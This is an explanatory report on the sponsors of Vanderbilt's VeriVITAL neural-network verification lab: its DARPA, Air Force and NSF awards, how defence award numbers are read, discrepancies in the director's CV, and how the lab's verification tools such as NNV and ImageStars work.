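# Who has funded the VeriVITAL lab: DARPA, the Air Force, NSF and other sponsors

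## The lab, its sponsors and how its funding is recorded

VeriVITAL, the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory, is a computer science research group at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. It develops mathematical methods and software for proving that neural networks and the machines they control behave safely. Its director, Taylor T. Johnson, finished a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois in 2013, taught at the University of Texas at Arlington for three years and joined Vanderbilt in 2016. In a CV dated 21 October 2025, Johnson lists three postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students, and puts the value of the sponsored research at about $34.5 million. Most of that came from the US Department of Defense, through bodies such as the research arms of the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research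 Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds time-limited programs with set technical goals. The largest civilian sponsor is the National Science Foundation (NSF).

The lab belongs to an institute that Vanderbilt founded in 1998 as the Institute for Software Integrated Systems. It became the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS, in September 2026, according to Vanderbilt University's *Institute For Software Integrated Systems*. ICONS studies large systems in which software connects the parts. Its *About Us* gives as examples a highway that human drivers share with AI-driven vehicles and a group of autonomous vehicles that assist soldiers on a mission. The institute has received more than $243 million in federal money since 1998, about 60 percent of it from the Defense Department, according to Vanderbilt University's *Department of Defense Funding at Vanderbilt*, which also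 describes the institute as intentionally designed to address defence needs.

### What the sponsors pay for

The ICONS staff profile describes Johnson's field as formal verification for cyber-physical systems. These are physical machines controlled by software, such as drones, cars and power converters. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries.

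A toy network has one input x, a sensor reading between 0 and 2, and one output y, a motor speed that must never exceed 2.5. One of its two neurons computes max(0, x − 1), the other computes max(0, 2 − x), and y is their sum. An engineer who tests x = 0, 1 and 2 gets speeds of 2, 1 and 1. All three are safe, but they don't guarantee a safe speed at untested inputs such as x = 0.37.

A verifier works with whole ranges of values. If x lies between 0 and 2, the first neuron's value lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 2, so y cannot exceed 3. This bound is too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5, because it adds the two neurons' maximum values, which never occur together. So the verifier splits the input range in half. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron stays at 0 and the second lies between 1 and 2, so y is at most 2. For x between 1 and 2, each neuron lies between 0 and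 1, so y is again at most 2. The two halves cover every possible reading, which proves that y stays below 2.5.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every output or state a system can reach. Neural network verification is formal verification of a trained network, and a typical requirement is that no small change to an image changes the label the network gives it. Verifying large networks is difficult because each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so researchers put much of their effort into computing bounds tight enough that they rarely need to split the problem into cases. The lab's main software for this is NNV, the Neural Network Verification tool, which Johnson says began development in 2018.

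### How to read an award

Every award has a principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project, and may also have co-PIs, who share responsibility for it. When several researchers share an award, each can list its full value on a CV. This headline amount can be many times the share that reaches one lab.

The money comes mostly as grants or contracts. Broadly, a grant supports research that a scientist has proposed, while a contract buys specified work for the government. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act, the choice depends on the relationship between the agency and the recipient, according to defence regulations republished on the site CustomsMobile. A contract therefore usually comes with tighter obligations, but readers cannot tell from the label alone how closely a sponsor steered the research.

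Defence award numbers show what kind of award each one is. Under *Subpart 4.16* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying, the first six characters identify the office that issues the award. They are followed by two digits for the fiscal year of signing, a letter for the type of instrument (C for a contract) and a serial number, according to CustomsMobile's *4.1603 Procedures*. Grants follow the same pattern with a digit in place of the letter. In *Information Reporting on Awards Subject to 31 U.S.C. Chapter 61*, from the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), 1 stands for a grant, 2 for a cooperative agreement and 3 for other instruments.

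Four office codes account for most of the lab's numbered defence awards:

| Code | Issuing office | Example from the lab's awards |
|---|---|---|
| FA9550 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research | FA9550-18-1-0122 |
| FA8750 | Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Rome, New York | FA8750-15-1-0105 |
| N00014 | Office of Naval Research | N00014-18-1-2184 |
| W911NF | Army Research Office | W911NF-16-1-0534 |

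Guides to these codes do not always agree, but FA9550 can correctly be labelled as either the Air Force Research Lab (AFRL) or the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), because AFOSR is part of AFRL, according to AFOSR's *Broad Agency Announcement*. Steiner's (2022) *Understanding Department of Defense Award Numbers*, a handout for staff at Morgan State University, lists the code under AFRL. AFOSR uses it in its own calls for proposals, including *Air Force Fiscal Year 2019 Young Investigator Research Program (YIP)*.

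The year in an award number can differ from the calendar year in which the project began. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so an AFOSR grant that began in December 2021 has the number FA9550-22-1-0019. The gap is much wider for the lab's summer 2017 project on drone swarms, whose number, FA8650-12-3-7255, belongs to fiscal 2012. Johnson's homepage lists that project under a Wright Brothers Institute program, so the money probably reached the lab under an older agreement between the Air Force and the institute.

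The biggest mistake to avoid is assuming that the office that issued a contract also funded it. DARPA funded contract FA8750-18-C-0089, which paid for Vanderbilt's part in its Assured Autonomy program, but AFRL's contracting officers signed and administered it. The contract number encodes AFRL's office in Rome (FA8750), fiscal 2018 (18), the fact that it is a contract (C) and a serial number (0089), but not DARPA. The Defense Department's announcement, carried by AFCEA, an association for military communications, also names AFRL in Rome as the "contracting activity" and omits DARPA. The source of the money appears in the procurement record. HigherGov's *FA875018C0089* lists FA8750 as the awarding office and HR0011, DARPA's code, as the funding office. It also traces the money to the defence-wide research account, which is separate from the Air Force's own.

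Such arrangements are routine. In the equivalent case for grants, the eCFR rules require an official who commits another defence component's money to report it under the program that provided the funds. SAM Daily's award notice *Assured Neuro-Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* (2023) confirms that the lab's later DARPA contract, FA8750-23-C-0518, also came from the Rome office. Sorting the lab's awards by prefix alone would attribute about $12.9 million of DARPA's money to the Air Force.

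Researchers also name their sponsors in acknowledgements. On the homepage, Johnson thanks eleven sponsors in alphabetical order, without amounts. The list includes both DARPA and the chip maker NVIDIA, whose one itemised award is $4,000 of donated hardware. An acknowledgement is good evidence that the researchers declared a sponsor's support, and readers can trace the award if it includes an award number. It doesn't give the amount, and when a paper lists several sponsors, it rarely specifies which of them paid for what. An acknowledgement also isn't evidence that a sponsor chose the question or influenced the answer.

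### The ledger, counted two ways

Johnson lists 30 awards and gives their total as about $34.45 million. The items add up to $34,452,731, but that includes a $240,000 industry award that Vanderbilt declined. The table leaves that award out.

| Sponsor | All 29 awards | Share | 19 awards Johnson led | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $31,611,940 | 92.4% | $2,078,940 | 49.0% |
| NSF | $2,434,790 | 7.1% | $2,149,790 | 50.7% |
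| Companies | $36,000 | 0.1% | $4,000 | 0.1% |
| US Department of Transportation and Vanderbilt | $130,001 | 0.4% | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$34,212,731** | | **$4,242,730** | |

Among the awards that Johnson led, NSF's total is slightly larger than the Defense Department's. The Defense Department looks like almost the lab's only sponsor when awards are compared by headline amount.

Most of the difference comes from three large team awards on which Johnson is a co-PI. They are the Science of Security Lablet, a multi-university security research project ($14.75 million), and the two DARPA contracts ($7.2 million and $5.67 million). Together they make up 81 percent of the total. Johnson names seventeen researchers at four universities for the Lablet alone, and neither the CV nor the homepage gives the portion that went to VeriVITAL. Defence sponsors account for 61 percent of the remaining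 $6.6 million, and NSF for 37 percent.

Neither column measures the lab's income. The first includes money that paid for other people's research. The second leaves out all the money that reached the lab through colleagues' awards, which must be a substantial sum. It also still includes some money that Johnson shared, such as a $750,000 NSF award for medical imaging with two co-PIs. Counting only the awards that Johnson marks as sole PI reduces the total to $2.23 million and raises the defence share back to 92 percent, because nearly all the NSF money that Johnson led involved partners. Defence sponsors lead clearly on every count except the one in the right-hand columns. How far they lead in money spent at the lab depends on the unknown split of the three team awards.

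### Gaps in the record

The CV is the fullest list available, but it is a researcher's own unaudited summary. Its biggest weakness is that it gives no award number for the Lablet, its largest item. Johnson's homepage doesn't give one either, so 43 percent of the total can't easily be checked against government records. In all, 14 of the 30 entries lack a number. Another entry has a typing error, N0014-16-1-3180, which is missing a zero that appears on the homepage. The CV's version has twelve characters, but defence numbers have thirteen under *Administrative and Information Matters* (2026), the Defense Department's supplement to the federal buying rules.

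The CV's funding list omits some support. The homepage shows an AFOSR grant for 2023 to 2024, FA9550-23-1-0135, on hyperproperties, which are requirements that compare several runs of a system. The CV lists only an earlier AFOSR award with a nearly identical title, worth $200,000. That amount might cover both, but the separate grant number suggests a second grant of unknown size. Johnson also names AFOSR among the lab's current sponsors but lists no active AFOSR award.

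The CV names Toyota, the Department of Energy and CEA (probably France's atomic energy commission) as sponsors but lists no award from any of them. The Department of Energy may be there because of a graduate fellowship that one of the lab's doctoral students won in 2024, which Johnson values at about $500,000. Two other students won defence fellowships, in 2019 and 2021. These fellowships pay for people who do the lab's research, but the $34 million doesn't include them.

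Dates and amounts also differ between records. Two of the four awards listed as "active" in the October 2025 CV had already passed their end dates. The CV gives March 2023 as the start of the second DARPA contract, while SAM Daily dates the award 1 June. Johnson counts the full $357,564 of a 2016 AFOSR grant and gives its end date as 2019, but the homepage lists the project as ending in 2017, after the move to Vanderbilt. If AFOSR stopped paying then, the total is somewhat too high.

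The largest known discrepancy, by contrast, is an undercount. The CV lists the Assured Autonomy contract at $7.2 million, roughly its original amount, but HigherGov shows that it grew to $9.9 million. Using the later figure would add $2.7 million to the ledger and raise the defence share from 92 to 93 percent.

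## Early Air Force and NSF support, 2014–2017

Johnson worked with the Air Force before the lab existed. In summer 2011, as a doctoral student, Johnson went to AFRL's Space Vehicles Directorate in Albuquerque to study how to prove that a satellite approaching another in orbit will not hit it. Johnson returned to AFRL in the summers of 2014 and 2015, as an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Arlington (UT-Arlington), this time to work with Stanley Bak and Steven Drager at the Information Directorate in Rome, New York. AFRL paid $27,980 for the 2014 stay, and AFOSR paid $43,575 for the 2015 stay. Two of the lab's early software tools, HyST and Hynger, came out of this work.

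### HyST and Hynger

Engineers often model a machine under software control as a hybrid automaton. It has a set of modes, such as "heater on" and "heater off", equations for how physical quantities change in each mode, and rules for switching between modes. Several programs can check these models, but each uses its own input format, so it is hard to try one model in several checkers. HyST translates models from the format of one checker, SpaceEx, into those of others, including Flow* and dReach, according to CPS-VO's *HyST*, a page on an online hub for cyber-physical systems research. VeriVITAL's *HyST*, the tool's code page, dates the project to Johnson's 2014 visit and says AFRL funded it. It also says HyST builds on Christopher Dillo and Sergiy Bogomolov's earlier program for reading SpaceEx files.

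Hynger looks for assumptions that nobody wrote down. *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (Nguyen, Hoque and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Johnson, Bak and Drager, illustrates the danger of such assumptions with a recall of 1.5 million Honda vehicles. Honda had improved a transmission bearing between model years without updating the control software to match, so the software could damage the transmission and stall the car. The Ariane 5 rocket failed for a similar reason. Its software came from Ariane 4 and relied on assumptions about the rocket's motion that no longer held because Ariane 5 had greater thrust.

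The method starts from a design in Simulink, a program in which engineers build a system from connected blocks. Hynger adds recording points to the blocks, runs the simulation and logs the values. An existing program called Daikon then searches the logs for simple patterns. If a variable x never exceeds 50, for example, Daikon may output the rule x ≤ 50. Engineers can compare these rules with the assumptions built into the software. A power converter's software might rely on an output between 4.9 and 5.1 volts. If someone replaces a component and the logged output now ranges from 4.8 to 5.2 volts, that assumption no longer holds, even though nobody changed the software. Nguyen and colleagues show that Hynger can detect this kind of mismatch in a converter.

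The proposed rules have the same weakness as testing, because they are based only on the runs that Daikon analyzed and may not hold in others. If a formal model of the system exists, a checker such as SpaceEx can test whether a rule always holds.

### From summer stipends to research grants

Johnson was the lead researcher on all the awards in this table.

| Sponsor | Amount | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
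| AFRL | $27,980 | May–Aug 2014 | Inferring physical specifications from software tests |
| AFRL | $499,546 | Apr 2015–Apr 2017 | Emergent behaviour in distributed systems |
| AFOSR | $43,575 | May–Jul 2015 | Detecting and limiting attacks on cyber-physical systems |
| NSF (CRII) | $174,634 | Jun 2015–Jun 2017 | Safe upgrades of cyber-physical systems |
| AFOSR | $397,806 | Aug 2015–Aug 2018 | Specification mismatches and safe upgrades |
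| NSF | $498,437 | Sep 2015–Aug 2019 | Testing the tools used to design cyber-physical systems |
| AFOSR (Young Investigator) | $357,564 | Aug 2016–Jul 2019 | Reusable formal verification |
| AFRL | $90,000 | May–Aug 2017 | Controlling drone swarms |
| AFOSR (Young Investigator) | $437,469 | Feb 2018–Jan 2021 | Understandable and reusable formal verification |

The six Air Force awards that began by 2017 add up to $1.42 million at full value, about twice the $673,071 from NSF.

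The 2014 summer project led to the research on mismatches and upgrades. It examined how to infer a physical system's specifications from tests of its software, and a year later both AFOSR and NSF were paying for larger projects on using such specifications. NSF's money came through its Research Initiation Initiative, CRII. CPS-VO's *CRII* describes a plan to watch for mismatches while a system runs and to keep it safe when one appears, using a design called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complicated one is about to cause harm. The stay at AFRL therefore seems to have shaped the lab's agenda, although the records do not show whether Johnson or the hosts in Rome suggested the subject.

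In other cases the Air Force paid for research in a direction that Johnson had already taken. AFRL's largest early award, for $499,546, was for work on emergence, which is group behaviour that no member's program specifies, such as the flocking of birds that each react only to their neighbours. Johnson had published work on safe flocking in 2011 with Sayan Mitra, Johnson's doctoral adviser, and had written a dissertation on verifying networks of hybrid automata. The drone project used StarL, a programming framework for groups of robots. Students under Johnson were using StarL at the University of Illinois in spring 2012, five years before AFRL paid for its use on drone swarms.

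With NSF's $498,437 grant, Johnson and Christoph Csallner, a computer scientist at UT-Arlington, looked for bugs in design tools such as Simulink, since a faulty tool can mislead the engineers who trust it. Their programs CyFuzz and SLForge generate random Simulink models for differential testing, in which researchers process the same model in different ways and treat any difference in the results as a possible bug.

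### Power electronics, NVIDIA and Toyota

Johnson also shared several awards with Ali Davoudi, a power electronics researcher at UT-Arlington. NSF gave $285,000 for fast, detailed simulation of electric machines from August 2015 to July 2018. NVIDIA's hardware donation in November 2014 was for a project with the same title. In September 2016, the Office of Naval Research gave $220,000 for a testbed for microgrids, which are small local power networks, and the Army Research Office gave $300,000 for microgrid research. Davoudi led the NSF, Navy and Army grants.

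Both military awards began a month after Johnson moved to Vanderbilt. The Navy's money was for equipment, and the Army's came from a program for historically Black and minority-serving institutions, so most of the $520,000 probably stayed in Texas. Johnson was already interested in power electronics, having supervised undergraduates in reachability analysis of power converters at Illinois in 2008. But the work was also connected to the Air Force projects. Johnson lists a 2017 paper on detecting false sensor data in microgrids among the results related to Hynger. Its other authors were Davoudi and Omar Beg, a doctoral student whom Johnson and Davoudi co-advised.

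Toyota's support is much harder to trace because the CV itemises no award for it. Johnson named the company as a sponsor again in a 2024 talk, but gave no amount, date or project title. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) also mentions continuing contact with Toyota and other companies about how to meet safety rules for machine-learning components. This shows a working relationship but not its monetary value.

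### Two Young Investigator awards and no CAREER award

AFOSR's Young Investigator Research Program supports scientists early in their careers. Johnson won a three-year grant from the program in February 2016, while at UT-Arlington, and it began that August, when Johnson moved to Vanderbilt. Johnson had to apply and compete again because of "contractual issues", according to the CV. The second application succeeded in October 2017, and its title differed from the first only by the added words "Understandable and". AFOSR chose 43 winners that year and gave them a total of about $19.1 million, according to Vanderbilt University's *Dr. Taylor Johnson Awarded AFOSR Grant through Young Investigator Research Program*. The average award was roughly $444,000, close to Johnson's $437,469.

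The two grants total $795,033, which probably overstates their combined value. By the CV's dates, they overlap by eighteen months, from February 2018 to July 2019. If the first grant instead stopped at the end of 2017, in line with the homepage, and AFOSR had paid it out evenly until then, about $169,000 of it would have been spent, and the two grants together would be worth about $606,000.

The NSF money moved with less trouble, but some grants have two award numbers, which makes them easy to count twice. The $174,634 CRII grant was number 1464311 in Texas, and CPS-VO's *CRII* (2017) lists the same project at Vanderbilt as number 1713253, running until June 2018. The grant for testing design tools also has two numbers.

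The CPS-VO records list Johnson's early NSF grant as a CRII award. CRII is a separate, smaller scheme than CAREER, the foundation's most prestigious grant for early-career faculty, and Johnson's CV lists no CAREER award. Readers may think Johnson holds one because Johnson attended an NSF workshop about CAREER awards in March 2015, and Vanderbilt University's *CPS verification expert wins Air Force young investigator research award* calls the AFOSR grant an "early career award".

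Johnson also mentions CAREER awards won by former members of the group, and other sources confirm at least one. Weiming Xiang, a postdoctoral researcher with Johnson from 2015 to 2019, won a CAREER award as an assistant professor at Augusta University. The university puts its value at $498,985, and CPS-VO's *CAREER* lists it as NSF award 2143351, running from June 2022 to May 2027. Xiang's project is about upgrading systems that rely on machine learning without making them unsafe, so it extends the subject of Johnson's CRII grant. VeriVITAL's total excludes this award because the money belongs to Augusta.

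Vanderbilt University's October 2017 notice of the second Young Investigator award listed fields such as control theory, software engineering and real-time systems. It did not mention neural networks, although the lab had already written its first paper about them, so the award is also not evidence that the Air Force requested research on neural networks. Vanderbilt's *Understandable and Reusable Formal Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems* does describe work on neural networks and hyperproperties, but it calls the project "Verification of Autonomous Systems", which is the title of a later AFOSR award, so it probably describes later work.

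### The first neural network paper

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, set out to compute a region that contains every output a network can produce from a given range of inputs. Hoang-Dung Tran was one of Johnson's doctoral students. Their method combines ordinary simulation with a guarantee about the inputs that nobody simulates:

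1. Cover the input range with small boxes, each reaching a distance δ from its centre in every direction.
2. Run the network once on the centre of each box.
3. For each box, compute the "maximum sensitivity" ε, a limit on how far the output can move when the input moves by at most δ.
4. Draw a box of radius ε around each simulated output. Together these boxes contain every possible output.
5. Compare them with the safety requirement.

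The proof depends on the third step. It requires that the activation functions, the formulas neurons apply to their inputs, never reverse direction. The common function tanh, for example, only rises. This property lets the researchers find the maximum sensitivity through convex optimisation, a class of problems that computers can solve reliably.

The last step has three possible results. If all the output boxes lie in the safe region, the network is safe. If any simulated output is unsafe, the network is unsafe. Otherwise the answer is "uncertain", and the user can try again with smaller boxes.

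The motor controller from the first section shows why smaller boxes help. Its input x lies between 0 and 2, and its speed, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x), must not exceed 2.5. A single box with centre 1 and radius 1 gives a simulated speed of 1. Each of the two neurons can change by at most 1, so the speed can change by at most 2 and might reach 3, which leaves the result uncertain. Four boxes of radius 0.25, centred at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, give simulated speeds of 1.75, 1.25, 1 and 1. Each neuron can now change by at most 0.25 and the speed by at most 0.5, so the speed cannot exceed 2.25 and the controller is safe.

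The paper's main example is a robot arm with two joints. A network with five hidden neurons learned to predict the position of the arm's end from the two joint angles, using data in which both angles lay between 75 and 105 degrees. The researchers wanted to know whether its predictions would stay within a safe area over a range wider than the training data, from 60 to 120 degrees. With δ = 0.05 radians, the answer was uncertain. They then tried 5,000 random inputs and found no unsafe output, but this did not prove safety. They proved it by reducing δ to 0.02.

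The proof requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving δ doubles the number of boxes along each input, so a network with two inputs needs four times as many simulations. In one of the paper's examples, the number rose from 25 to 100. With ten inputs it would rise about a thousandfold, and a small image has hundreds of inputs, so the method could not verify an image classifier over a full range of possible pixel values.

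The lab followed it with two papers in February 2018. *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* passes boxes through a network one layer at a time, using direct formulas to bound each layer's output. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* deals with systems that have neural network controllers. These controllers, like the motor controller, use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each neuron is either off or on, so a layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For any one combination the layer is a linear function, so the researchers can compute its exact output as a flat-sided shape, or polytope, and then collect the shapes. In the 2024 talk, Johnson showed a network with three inputs and seven layers of seven neurons that produced 1,250 polytopes.

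### Did the work come before DARPA's money?

The 2017 paper that marked the lab's turn to neural networks acknowledges no sponsor in its first version, whose title page is dated 14 August 2017. The most likely source of funding is the Air Force and NSF grants of the time, perhaps along with university funds. This is an inference from dates, since Tran joined the group in 2015 and Xiang joined that November.

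DARPA's funding came after the paper and both follow-ups. DARPA's contract under its Assured Autonomy program, which funded research on guaranteeing the safety of machines that learn, began on 2 April 2018, more than seven months after the date on the paper.

The lab could still have known that funding was coming. In July, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy* (2017) reported DARPA's plans, and researchers had until 10 August to register for a briefing. DARPA (2017) scheduled the briefing for 15 August, the day after the date on the paper. The agency announced the program on 16 August and issued its call for proposals, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), on 18 August, with an October deadline. The February 2018 papers came after that deadline, so they are weaker evidence of an independent choice than the first paper.

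The work on the first paper probably began before the July report, since a few weeks would have been a short time to develop the method, prove it correct and test it on a robot arm. In the 2024 talk, Johnson dated the lab's work on verifying AI to "~2016", which would put its start well before DARPA's public plans, although this is a rough date recalled years later. The lab also had good scientific reasons to take up the problem, which was already attracting attention. The paper cites several earlier attempts to verify neural networks, including Reluplex, a tool that other researchers had released earlier in 2017. The lab's method was of a familiar kind, and the paper also cites simulation-based tools for hybrid systems by Mitra, Johnson's former adviser, and by Bak, the collaborator from AFRL. The lab had results before DARPA paid for any of the work.

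## DARPA's Assured Autonomy contract and the awards beside it, 2018–2020

DARPA began funding the lab in April 2018 through Assured Autonomy, a large military program in which the lab had a small part. DARPA had created the program because trials alone could not realistically prove that a self-driving machine was safe. In a briefing for bidders, it cited an estimate by the research institute RAND that such proof could take 11 billion miles of test driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

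### What DARPA asked for

The program covered machines with learning-enabled components, which get their behaviour from training. When DARPA announced it, the agency pointed out that existing safety standards assume a machine stops learning once it enters service. DARPA wanted "continual assurance" instead. Under its definition, engineers show provisionally, at design time, that the machine is safe and works correctly. They then keep checking and updating that judgement during operation, because the machine and its surroundings may change.

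Engineers usually justify trusting a machine with an assurance case, a chain of reasoning that links evidence to safety claims. When the machine has learned components, some of that evidence holds only under certain conditions. For example, a proof about a steering network might hold only in clear water, so the vehicle also needs software that detects when the water turns murky. DARPA divided the research into four technical areas and suggested targets for three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months.

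| Technical area | Task | Sample targets for phases 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design for assurance | Tools for designing and verifying machines that learn | Systems with 20, 40 and 100 dimensions |
| Assurance monitoring and control | Safety checks during operation | Checks add 50%, 30% and 10% to the computing load |
| Dynamic assurance | Assurance cases that software re-evaluates during operation | 10, 100 and 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence |
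| Integration and experimentation | Test vehicles and problems to solve on them | Physical trials cut to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 |

Dimensions here are the quantities that describe a system's state, such as position and speed. DARPA gave the targets only as examples and told bidders to propose their own measures. It also barred teams supplying test vehicles from winning contracts to develop the assurance technology.

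DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the vehicles from the first phase. Boeing supplied a small aircraft, which had to taxi along a centreline, avoid obstacles and stop if something obscured its camera. The Army supplied a Polaris MRZR off-road vehicle. Northrop Grumman supplied an undersea vehicle and worked with teams from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania.

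### The contract and its growth

The Defense Department received 34 offers and awarded Vanderbilt $7,196,463, according to its April 2018 announcement, which HigherGov reprints. DARPA planned several awards in each technical area, so the 34 offers were not all competing for one contract. The contract covered the university's costs without a fee, and the government committed $255,848 at the start. HigherGov gives the start date as 26 April 2018, rather than 2 April.

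The work was due to end in April 2022, but the government later extended it to 30 August 2024 and raised the contract's value by 38 percent, to $9,917,853. About $958,000 of the total, equal to roughly a third of the increase, came from pandemic relief laws such as the CARES Act. HigherGov does not show whether the relief money paid for extra research or covered the cost of delays.

Gabor Karsai, a Vanderbilt computer scientist, led the project. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists four co-PIs: Xenofon Koutsoukos, Taylor Johnson, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey. Johnson's list has Ted Bapty in place of Dubey. An older Vanderbilt project page lists the funding as $7.4 million, but none of these records shows how the money was divided among the investigators. An equal split of the final value among five people would give each about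 $2 million, more than twice the largest award Johnson has led. The actual split may have been very different, but even half of an equal share would have been a major source of money for the lab.

### Three lines of work and an undersea vehicle

The first part of the project was formal verification of neural networks, which is the lab's speciality.

The second part developed assurance monitors, which warn when a network receives inputs unlike its training data. Most of them used inductive conformal prediction, in which developers set some examples aside, score how unusual each one is, and compare every new input with those scores. If a sonar reading is more unusual than 98 of 100 set-aside examples, the monitor assigns low confidence to the network's answer. Monitors complement verification because a proof about one range of inputs doesn't cover inputs outside it.

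The third part combined both methods in a toolchain, also named ALC, in which engineers could design a machine, train and verify its networks, and build the assurance case. The team demonstrated it on a small robot that moved like an undersea vehicle and carried sonar and laser sensors.

In the first-phase trial with Northrop Grumman, the undersea vehicle had to inspect structures on the seafloor without a map of the area. DARPA reported that learned components let it finish with only basic guidance and combine what would normally be several missions into one. In its report, DARPA credited Vanderbilt with the toolchain but did not mention NNV or give failure rates. The program manager, Sandeep Neema, cautioned that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

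In *Research Summary*, Musau, one of Johnson's doctoral students, describes the lab's part in this work. Musau used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a controller to follow a pipe and avoid obstacles. The team derived a mathematical model of the vehicle from data Musau collected, then used the model for reachability analysis with tools that included NNV.

### How NNV works

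The lab's first neural network method covered the input range with boxes, and the number of boxes grew too fast for networks with many inputs. NNV's main method uses star sets, which other researchers, including Stanley Bak, had already used to check large linear systems. A star set describes infinitely many points with one centre c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and limits on how far one may move in each direction:

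x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

The last part stands for a list of linear constraints on the numbers α. Many steps in a neural network only multiply and add. For these, NNV transforms the centre and the directions and leaves the constraints unchanged, which is quick and exact.

The difficulty comes with ReLU neurons that may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others. The motor controller from the earlier sections has an input x between 0 and 2 and a speed of max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x), which must not exceed 2.5. As a star set, the input is x = 1 + α, with α between −1 and 1. The second neuron receives 1 − α, which is never negative, so it passes the value on. The first receives α, which can be positive or negative.

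NNV can deal with the first neuron in two ways:

- **Exact analysis** splits the set where α = 0. On the negative side the speed is 1 − α, which lies between 1 and 2. On the positive side it is α + 1 − α, which is always 1.
- **Approximate analysis** keeps a single set and replaces the neuron's output with a new variable β. Three constraints, β ≥ 0, β ≥ α and β ≤ (α + 1)/2, confine β to a triangle that contains every true output. The speed is then β + 1 − α, which cannot exceed 2.

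The box calculation gave a limit of 3 and had to split the input range to prove safety. The star set gives a limit of 2 without splitting because it tracks that both neurons depend on the same α.

Each uncertain neuron can double the number of sets in exact analysis. Approximate analysis avoids this growth but may include outputs the network can never produce. It can still prove that a network is safe, but if its set touches the unsafe region, the tool has to search for a real failure or return "unknown".

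In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested exact and approximate analysis on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For one safety property, exact analysis settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds, compared with 28,454 for the earlier tool Reluplex and 416 for ReluVal, another group's tool. Approximate analysis took 52 seconds but settled 29 cases.

NNV can also check a network together with the machine it controls, which was closer to DARPA's main interest. Tran and colleagues tested a cruise controller that had to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front braked hard. In a simplified model, the controller was safe if the front car started at 27 to 30 metres per second and unsafe at lower speeds. When the researchers added a small friction term, it was unsafe at every speed they tried. They had trained it on the simplified model, which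 suggests that controllers trained only in simulation may be unsafe in real conditions.

### ImageStars and the VGG-16 goal

Vanderbilt's project page lists a goal of verifying networks such as VGG-16, an image classifier, in less than 60 minutes. VGG-16 and the larger VGG-19 each have more than 100 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) extended star sets to networks of this size in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*.

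An ImageStar uses whole images as the centre and directions. If one pixel of a photograph may vary, the centre is the photograph and the single direction is an image blank except at that pixel. Image classifiers slide small filters across a picture, and NNV can apply the same filters directly to the centre and direction images.

The networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of pixels. Suppose a block contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The largest value is 4 + α if α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise. Exact analysis splits the set at α = −1. Approximate analysis again adds a variable, constrained to be at least 4 + α, at least 3 and at most 6.

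To find where such choices arise, NNV needs the range of every pixel. Computing every range exactly could take about ten hours for one large layer, so NNV first estimates the ranges quickly, then computes exact ones only where a choice is still possible.

For the VGG test, the researchers took 20 photographs of bell peppers and used DeepFool, an existing attack method, to make slightly altered versions that the networks mislabelled. They then changed each original 96, 97 or 98 percent of the way to its altered version. From there, they used NNV to try to prove that the label would stay correct over the next one or two ten-millionths of the way.

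With approximate analysis, NNV proved this for 17 of the 20 photographs on VGG-16 at all three levels. On VGG-19, it did so for all 20 at the first two levels and 19 at the third. Reported times ranged from 314 to 339 seconds on a desktop computer. In a separate test with one photograph, exact analysis of VGG-19 took up to 1,770 seconds. At the 98 percent level, it also found an altered photograph of a pepper that VGG-19 labelled a strawberry, while approximate analysis returned only "unknown".

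All these times meet the 60-minute goal, but the goal leaves out the size of the input set, which Tran and colleagues found to be the most important factor. They wrote that all methods, including their own, could handle large networks only with small input sets. Their VGG input sets were tiny pieces of a single line between two images. A much stronger test would let each of an image's roughly 150,000 colour values vary separately. Memory alone makes this hard, because 100 uncertain neurons early in VGG-19 would produce a set of about 2.4 gigabytes.

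ImageStars were also not needed to meet the goal. The researchers' own implementation of DeepPoly, another group's method, proved the same share of the VGG cases, usually in about the same time. ImageStars did much better on a medium-sized network that reads handwritten digits, proving 88 of 100 cases in the hardest setting, compared with 38 for DeepPoly.

The Vanderbilt team probably set the goal itself, since DARPA did not mention VGG-16 in its 2017 briefing and told bidders to choose their own measures. The project page links to a DARPA article from January 2020, only three months before the lab released its VGG results. Vanderbilt may therefore have published the 60-minute figure when the lab already knew it could meet that goal.

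### Which sponsor paid for NNV

DARPA supported NNV "in part", according to Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio*, a page on the program's tool-sharing site. The April 2020 preprints on NNV and ImageStars acknowledge no sponsor in their main text. This is weak evidence about their funding, because researchers often add acknowledgements only to the published version.

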